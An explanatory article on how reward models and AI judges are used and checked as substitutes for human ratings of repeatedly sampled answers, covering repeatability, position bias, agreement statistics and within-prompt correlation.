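# Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for human ratings of repeated answers, and how consistency and diversity are measured

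## What is repeated sampling, and what does an automatic judge do in it?

Repeated sampling means drawing many answers to the same prompt from the same language model, with the model's randomness left on. The answers to one prompt form a candidate pool. Researchers draw such pools to study how a model behaves when asked the same question repeatedly, or to get a better answer by choosing one from the pool. In both cases, they need to know how good each answer is. The natural measure is a human reference rating, which is the average of several people's ratings of one answer.

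Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, though. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, 125,000 in all. They collected human ratings for 750 of these answers, with 25 ratings per answer. Rating all 125,000 that many times would have taken more than three million ratings. So researchers commonly have a model score the answers instead. Some use a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences and gives each answer a single number, with higher meaning more preferred. Others use an AI judge, a general language model prompted to rate an answer or compare two. Either model's output is an automatic score, and its usefulness depends on whether it tracks how people would have judged the answers.

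### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the probabilities for later tokens, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. For example, if a model gives "river" a probability of 0.5, "thief" 0.3 and "weaver" 0.2 after the words "Time is a", about half of the answers that begin this way will describe time as a river.

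Two settings control the draw. Temperature, written t, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, each probability P(x) becomes

P_t(x) = P(x)^(1/t) / Σ_y P(y)^(1/t)

At t = 1, the probabilities don't change. At t = 0.5, "river" rises to 0.66 and "weaver" falls to 0.11; at t = 2, they are 0.42 and 0.26. As t approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as t grows very large, all tokens become equally likely.

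The other setting, top-p, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.7, "river" and "thief" remain, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and "weaver" is dropped. The set shrinks when the model is nearly certain and grows when many continuations are plausible. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as the advantage of top-p over keeping a fixed number of tokens.

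These settings give only limited control over how much the answers vary. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that many commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero, because of floating-point effects in the hardware. Raising the randomness does not guarantee variety either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that top-p had no consistent effect on how alike the stories were, and that temperature mattered appreciably for only one model, the one at the supervised fine-tuning stage (training on example answers). Some providers are also withdrawing the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can return an error if they set temperature or top-p. Anyone studying such a model may have to accept the provider's settings.

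### What researchers ask of a pool

Researchers may want to know how good the answers in a pool are on average and how good the best one is. They may also want to measure the pool's consistency (how far the answers agree in content or in success) or its diversity (how much they differ in wording, meaning or idea). Whether agreement is welcome depends on the prompt. Ten answers to "What is the capital of Kenya?" should match. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes "List a capital city in Africa" in its test of diversity because the prompt has many right answers. Most benchmarks cannot show whether a model's answers agree or differ. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated a model on a single or best answer.

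The table illustrates these quantities with six answers to "Write a metaphor about time", a prompt that Jiang and colleagues used. The answers and all their numbers are invented. In the study, most answers from the 25 models compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

| Answer | Central image | Human mean (1–5) | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | river | 3.9 | 2.1 |
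| B | river | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| C | river | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| D | thief | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| E | weaver | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| F | off-topic | 2.0 | -1.5 |

The raters find A to E about equally good, with the thief slightly ahead. The reward model also gives F a low score, but its scores have a clear gap between the rivers and the other two metaphors that the raters' scores don't have. The three rivers form one idea group, a set of answers that count as saying the same thing.

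### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six answers yield fifteen. The researchers then removed the final layer of a language model, which produces tokens, and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

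The Bradley-Terry formula links those numbers to the labelers' choices. It dates from 1952, and its classic use is ranking sports teams from the results of their matches. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that a labeler prefers a to b is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

A difference of zero gives a 50% chance of winning. In the example, A leads B by 0.1, so the formula gives A a 52% chance of beating B. A leads D by 0.9, which gives it a 71% chance, and leads F by 3.6, which gives it a 97% chance.

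Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the choices labelers made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner. The penalty is 0.34 if a labeler prefers A to D and 1.24 if the labeler prefers D, in which case the update raises D's score relative to A's. With enough such pairs, the difference between two scores comes to estimate the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

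Only the difference enters the formula, and this limits what a score can mean. Add 10 to all six scores, so that A has 12.1 and F has 8.5, and every probability stays exactly where it was. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general result. Take any function f(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to the scores:

(r(x, a) + f(x)) − (r(x, b) + f(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

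Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal which f(x) is right, because the preferences are the same for every f(x). A metaphor about time that scores 2.1 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a recipe that scores 1.4. The zero point is a convention. The InstructGPT researchers, for instance, shifted their scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged 0.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, treat raw preference scores as not comparable across prompts. They replace each score with the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt would score lower. They make an exception for reward models that measure correctness in mathematics or code, whose scores are comparable across prompts. Preference scores are not comparable partly because the usual practice is to collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt.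 Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in this restriction. Comparing answers to different prompts would link the prompts' scores.

Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each answer has one fixed value, each labeler perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, labelers disagree only because their biases differ. That seems a strong assumption for metaphors, where one reader may simply like thieves better than rivers. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so disagreement is not rare.

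### The AI judge

An AI judge doesn't need its own preference data. The researcher describes what counts as a good answer, and a general language model applies that description. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the model gives a single answer an absolute score, from pairwise judging, where it picks one of two answers to the same instruction.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, publishes the wording of a pointwise and a pairwise judge prompt. The pointwise prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. The pairwise prompt shows the judge a question with two answers and asks for A, B or a tie, allowing a tie only if the answers are truly indistinguishable. It also asks how confident the judge is, from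 1 to 5.

Pointwise judging can produce many more ties than pairwise judging. Landesberg's pointwise judge, GPT-5, could give 101 different scores but used about twenty, so about two thirds of its comparisons between similar candidates were ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, switching from the pointwise to the pairwise prompt cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

Pairwise judging, however, requires more judgments. Six answers need six pointwise ratings but 15 pairwise comparisons, and 32 answers need 496 comparisons. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had pools of 32 answers but gave their AI judges only five pairs from each. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating D, D beating E and E beating A, and then they do not yield a ranking.

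### Best-of-N

The simplest way to act on automatic scores is best-of-N, which draws N answers, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. With the six metaphors, N is 6 and the user gets A instead of D, the raters' favourite. The loss is small here because A's mean human rating is 3.9 and D's is 4.0, while an answer picked at random would average about 3.6. Most of the gain over a random pick comes from avoiding F.

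Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the arbitrary constant doesn't change which answer it picks. Adding 10 to every score, or doubling them all, still returns A. A larger N raises the expected top score, though by less with each extra answer. Experiments are needed to tell whether the human rating also rises.

### Three uses of a score

Researchers use automatic scores to compare models on average, to pick one answer from several, and to weight a measure of diversity. Each use requires the scores to agree with human ratings in a different way.

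To compare models, a team averages the scores of each model's answers over many prompts. Landesberg shows that errors on single answers average out as the number of prompts grows, as long as some scores are too high and others too low. A judge can therefore compare models well and still choose badly from a pool of answers to one prompt. If both models answer the same prompts, the unknown constant in each prompt's scores also cancels out. Averaging does not remove a judge's bias towards one model's habits, such as writing longer answers.

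Picking one answer from a pool offers no such protection, because each pool is a single decision. The automatic scores have to rank answers to the same prompt as people would, especially at the top. Researchers check this with the within-prompt correlation, which compares automatic and human scores after subtracting each prompt's average from both.

When a diversity measure is weighted by reward scores, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Zhang and colleagues draw ten answers per prompt, group them by idea, and give credit only to the first answer from each group. The credit depends on that answer's reward score and shrinks by a fifth with each further place in the sequence, on the assumption that a user may stop reading. The measure sums these credits, so people would have to agree on how much better one answer is than another.

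Raw reward scores cannot show how much one answer is worth relative to another, because adding the same number to every score changes the ratios but fits the same preferences equally well. In the table, the thief scores 1.2 and the best river 2.1, so the thief is worth 57% as much. Adding 10 to every score raises that to 93%. Zhang and colleagues converted the raw scores to a scale from 1 to 10, but they set that scale using GPT-4's quality scores, so it is based on another AI judge's ratings rather than those of a panel of people. In a later version of the benchmark, an outside language model does both the grouping and the scoring. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 for this to check its results, because the reward model that had trained its models came from the same family as the benchmark's usual scorer.

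## Does a judge agree with itself, and does that make it right?

An AI judge's verdicts are often random in the same way as the answers it scores, so it can give the same answer two different scores. Repeatability is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it scores an answer again, and validity is how closely its verdicts match those of people. Both are properties of the judge, while consistency is about whether the answers agree with one another.

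A judge with no repeatability can't be valid, because its scores are random and don't depend on the answers. But a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, a judge that gave every river metaphor 90 and every thief metaphor 40 would give the same scores on every run, even if readers disagreed with them.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers use the same statistics to compare a judge's verdicts with its own earlier verdicts and with human ones. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match, but some matches would occur by chance. In this invented example, a person and a judge each sort 100 answers into good and poor.

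| | Person: good | Person: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge: poor | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. Now suppose the judge had called 85% of the answers good and 15% poor without reading them. The two would agree on "good" for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the answers and on "poor" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, or 71% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge fills:

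κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The example gives (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. Kappa is low partly because the judge missed 10 of the 20 poor answers, but it also depends on the mix of good and poor answers. If the person and the judge had each called half of the answers good, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

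Krippendorff's alpha extends this idea to any number of raters or runs, and to numerical scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 indicates good reliability and about 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. In the table, alpha is also about 0.48. On a five-point scale, the researcher can give a disagreement between 1 and 5 more weight than a disagreement between 4 and 5.

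For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs:

ICC = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_runs)

Suppose a judge's scores on a ten-point scale vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the answers range widely in quality, with a standard deviation of 3, the intraclass correlation is 9 / 9.25 = 0.97. If the answers' quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, although the judge is as noisy as before. A high correlation on a varied test set therefore doesn't show that a judge can reliably rank similar answers to one prompt.

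*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only this variation, KR-20 moved from 0.01 to 0.68.

Pairwise judging needs a further check, because the judge may favour an answer for being placed first or second. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the researcher swaps the two answers. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first-placed answer wins, counted over both orders. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeatability if the order stayed fixed, but its flip rate would be 1 and its position bias 0.5.

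### Repeatable judges with a position bias

Some widely used judges come part of the way towards that extreme. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons of chatbot conversations that people had labelled as a win for either side or a tie
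- JudgeBench, with 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer

They set the temperature to 0 and turned off caching so each repeat was a fresh run. They also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it, so judges that reason first might behave differently.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the best kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

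Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels. That explains only a small part of the gap, since raw agreement of 85% would still give a kappa of 0.78. Human ties probably explain much of the rest. The researchers left out pairs that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but they don't describe doing the same for kappa. If kappa included those pairs, picking a winner in a tied pair would lower a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. In that case, the 85% figure covers only pairs where people had a clear preference, and we can infer little from it about how the judge handles answers that people find equally good, such as the river, thief and weaver metaphors.

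The choice of benchmark also changed which judges looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table shows 15.) The judges' kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a small difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different things, and a judge that matches people's preferences in conversation can still miss errors in a proof.

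The researchers measured repeatability for 17 of the judges by running each item three to five times. The average alpha on MT-Bench was 0.944. Qwen 3 8B had the highest, 0.992, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.988. These two judges also had the largest position biases of all 21, at 0.192 and 0.125. Qwen's verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, and on 37% of JudgeBench pairs, where its kappa was only 0.29. Someone who ran it repeatedly in a single order would see almost no variation and could conclude that it was reliable.

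A judge can be highly repeatable without this fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had alphas above 0.95 and flip rates below 4% on MT-Bench. But a judge with low position bias can still flip often. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, yet its bias was only 0.02, presumably because flips towards the first and second positions largely cancelled out. Such flips may average out when two models are compared, but the answer picked from a single pool can still depend on the order.

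### Why studies find such different repeatability

A year earlier, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found much lower repeatability in *Rating Roulette*. They ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. The table gives alpha across the three runs on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where the judge only has to decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.

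| Judge | MT-Bench | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On a third benchmark, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. On SummaC, adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed alpha.

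Other studies report nearly perfect repeatability. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score a model's sentence completions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Over three runs on 100 completions, the intraclass correlation was 0.977, and 94% received the same score every time.

Temperature probably accounts for much of the difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, while Schreiber and Goldstein used 0, as did Norman and colleagues. At temperature 0, Llama 3.3 70B had an alpha of 0.954 on MT-Bench, against 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B at 0.6. The model versions and the sets of comparisons also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of temperature.

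In the main experiment of *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of them then scored some of the essays again at temperature 0, which removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

A judge's scores can vary even at temperature 0. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's scores varied over ten runs with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. A higher temperature also doesn't always make a judge less stable overall. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of judges' verdicts on pairs of answers at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For Qwen3-4B, the difficulty of the comparison mattered far more than the temperature. Its instability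 stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 on an easier set of pairs and at about 0.38 on a harder one.

A judge's consistency also depends on the task and rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored one short completion at a time on one scale, whereas an MT-Bench judge compares two conversations on several qualities and can declare a tie. Schreiber and Goldstein probably also raised the intraclass correlation by choosing roughly equal numbers of completions with low, middling and high scores, which made differences between completions large compared with differences between runs. A judge that uses only a few scores, like Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, is more likely to repeat one, which raises the share of identical scores.

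Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable, but there is no sign that it makes the judge more accurate. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning randomness off lowered accuracy against human labels from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between single runs, so they are too small to establish the trade-off between repeatability and accuracy that Haldar and Hockenmaier infer from them.

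Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed almost perfectly with itself, but much less with another judge. When GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 completions with the same instructions, alpha between the two judges was 0.627, and their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points out of 10.

### A direct comparison with human ratings

Two judges can disagree even if one of them matches people well. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured repeatability and agreement with people on the same answers. An instruction-tuned GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, produced three answers to each of 100 questions on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people rated each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small, locally run judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times with a shared rubric.

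| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's, but its errors were larger. Its scores for the same answer typically varied by less than a third of a point between runs, yet they were off by almost 28 points on average. Both judges tended to score too high. Qwen's higher correlation could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals of the two correlations overlap widely, but its average error was clearly lower.

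The correlations with human ratings also varied by subject. On factual questions, they were 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen. On writing, the subject closest to the metaphor example, they were 0.16 and 0.13. Each subject had only 60 answers, so these figures are rough.

The human raters in this study agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters. By contrast, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of only 0.478 between people on MT-Bench, although the raw agreement was 82.7%. Many of GPT-2's answers may have been plainly right or plainly useless, which would make agreement easier. In any case, disagreement among the raters can't explain why the judges did so badly.

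The study shows that a very repeatable judge can still match human ratings poorly, but not how common this is among stronger judges. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature. The correlations also pool answers to all the questions, so they don't show whether the judges could rank the three answers to any one question.

### What averaging several runs removes

A common response to an unstable judge is to run it several times and average the scores. This works on errors that change from run to run. If each run adds independent random error with variance σ²_runs, and the judge also makes a lasting error on each answer with variance σ²_lasting, the error variance of an average of k runs is

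σ²_lasting + σ²_runs / k

Running the judge more times shrinks only the second term. The lasting errors remain, including general severity, biases such as favouring longer answers, and misreadings of a particular answer that the judge repeats every time.

Sunkavalli's essay scores can be used to estimate the size of these errors. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the total variation in scores. Differences in how harsh the judges were overall accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about individual essays for another 14.3%. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

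A constant difference in severity doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks. Disagreements about individual answers do change the order, and they were almost twice as large as the variation between runs. Leaving severity aside, a single run had an error with a standard deviation of about 73 points. Averaging three runs would reduce this to 64 and ten runs to 60, but no number of runs could bring it below 59 because, as Sunkavalli points out, replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. These figures leave out mistakes that all 12 judges share, since the calculation counts those as differences between essays.

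A majority vote over several runs behaves similarly. If a judge gives the right verdict on a particular pair in 70% of runs, a vote over three runs is right 78% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of runs, the vote is right 22% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, so it helps overall if that verdict is right more often than wrong. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a vote over three runs raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Llama, 2.5 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Qwen3. Voting would barely help judges as repeatable as Tiwari's.

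Averaging can also remove a bias if the researcher varies its cause. For example, having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for the first position, but averaging ten runs in the same order preserves it.

Using several different judges helps more than rerunning one, because the errors that persist across a judge's runs partly differ from those of other judges. Dalerci and colleagues found that scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between repeated runs of one judge. For instance, when checking whether answers were faithful to a source text, GPT-4o mini required the text to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference, and rerunning either judge would only repeat its own standard.

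But different judges also share many errors. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. With k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

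n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more similar judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 67.5% for the average one. A panel therefore protects against choosing a poor judge, but it adds little if the researcher already knows which judge is best.

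*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors, so even a unanimous verdict from such a panel needs to be checked against human ratings.

### Testing stability by rewording

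Repeated runs are even less informative for a reward model. It draws no tokens at random, so scoring identical text twice gives the same number, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The same applies to an AI judge whose output is deterministic. Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt measure only the randomness in generating the verdict, and recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions instead.

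*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes first checking whether a judge is stable across several versions of the prompt, and comparing it with people only if it passes. One of the two criteria for passing is a reliability coefficient above 0.7. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, so a good judge could fail on a set of answers of similar quality.

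Rewording the scoring rubric can substantially change the ranking of judges from lenient to severe. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking stayed much the same in Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but in English the correlation was only 0.56.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models by changing the text they score. It altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors and putting extra spaces around punctuation, and checked whether the reward model still ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. For a reward model trained in the standard way, paraphrasing the prompt and both answers lowered accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety questions. Some other changes lowered accuracy more. In the mathematics pairs, correct answers always presented the result in one format and wrong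 answers in another. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

These drops understate how often the ranking changed. If rewording corrects some rankings and spoils others, the gains and losses partly cancel in the accuracy figure. A researcher planning to use a reward model on candidate pools should therefore count how often two answers swap order, and especially how often the top answer changes.

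Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the average drop over all the changes shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Dedicated reward models were much more stable under paraphrase than general-purpose models, but a model could be stable under rewording and still give systematically wrong scores.

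Paraphrasing an answer can also change how good it is, especially if the answer is a metaphor, where the exact wording is much of what readers rate. Rewording only the prompt avoids this problem. If "Write a metaphor about time" becomes "Compose a metaphor for time", the six answers stay the same and people's ratings of them should hardly change, so a large change in the reward model's ranking would be a sign of a fault in the model.

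## Do automatic scores rank answers to the same prompt as people do?

Researchers often check automatic scores with a single correlation with human ratings across answers to many prompts. That correlation can be high even if the scores put the answers to every prompt in the wrong order. It can also be high only because the scores separate a few terrible answers from the rest.

### Three measures of correlation

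Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If S_i is the automatic score of answer i, H_i is its human reference rating, and a bar marks an average, the formula is

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(H_i − H̄) / √(Σ(S_i − S̄)² × Σ(H_i − H̄)²)

Spearman's correlation applies this formula to the answers' ranks instead of their scores, so only the order counts. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of answers that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. All three measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

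For the six metaphors about time, Pearson's correlation between the reward scores and the mean human ratings is 0.94, Spearman's is 0.47 and Kendall's is 0.36. Pearson's is so high because F, the off-topic answer, is far below the others on both scales and contributes 84% of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula. Without F, the three correlations fall to −0.10, 0.05 and 0, so the reward scores separate F from the other answers but don't predict how people order the remaining five.

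### Prompt averages and remainders

A pooled correlation treats all answers to all prompts as one long list. To see what goes into it, split each score into the average for its prompt and a remainder:

S(x, i) = S̄(x) + s(x, i)

H(x, i) = H̄(x) + h(x, i)

The average S̄(x) is high if answers to prompt x tend to score well. The remainder s(x, i) is how far the score of answer i lies above or below that average. Best-of-N depends only on the remainders, because all candidates for a prompt share the same average. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between s and h.

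In this invented example, people and a judge both score answers to an easy prompt much higher than answers to a hard one.

| Prompt | Answer | Human mean (1–5) | Judge score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 4.2 | 80 |
| Easy | 2 | 4.0 | 85 |
| Easy | 3 | 3.8 | 90 |
| Hard | 1 | 2.2 | 40 |
| Hard | 2 | 2.0 | 45 |
| Hard | 3 | 1.8 | 50 |

The judge puts the answers to each prompt in exactly the wrong order, so the within-prompt correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.93. Best-of-3 with this judge would return the worst answer to both prompts.

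In general, the pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

r_pooled = √(B_S × B_H) × r_between + √(W_S × W_H) × r_within

B_S and B_H are the between-prompt shares of the variance in the automatic and human scores, and W_S and W_H are the within-prompt shares. If most of the variance is between prompts, the within-prompt correlation hardly affects the total correlation.

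### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg applied this split to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. Each answer had a GPT-5 score from the pointwise prompt and a reference label between 0 and 1.

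The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. By the formula, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could still have had a pooled correlation of about 0.41.

Two further measures show what this means for best-of-N. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the judge's choice is also the best answer according to the labels. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

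recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random)

Each term is the average label of the answers the method returns. In the metaphor example, recovery is (3.9 − 3.57) / (4.0 − 3.57) = 77%, even though the top choice is wrong.

Landesberg's judge had a top-1 accuracy of 31.6%, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Its recovery was 21.0%.

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ, if both kinds of score follow a normal distribution within each prompt and there are no ties. With both on a standard scale, an answer's expected quality is ρ times its automatic score, so picking the highest score brings, on average, ρ times the improvement that picking the best answer would bring. For this judge the formula gives 27%, a little above the 21% it achieved. Landesberg attributes much of the difference to ties. The judge scored about two thirds of the pairs equally and almost always gave its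 top score to at least two answers, so the final choice was usually made at random among the top-scoring answers.

The relation held fairly well when Landesberg tried five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
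| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and it can also rise without improving any choice. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores with a curve that kept their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

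Including an obviously bad answer also makes a judge look better. Each prompt in the dataset had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer. Adding it raised the main judge's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four. F has the same effect among the metaphors, where recovery falls from 77% to 17% without it. Tests of a judge therefore need to use pools of answers similar to those the judge will choose from.

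### The labels may not be human

All of Landesberg's main figures depend on reference labels that the paper takes as supplied with the data, without showing that they are human ratings. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what looks like the same dataset, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five model set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Its reference labels came from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg later used as the judge. If the labels are the same, the later study compares AI scores with other AI scores.

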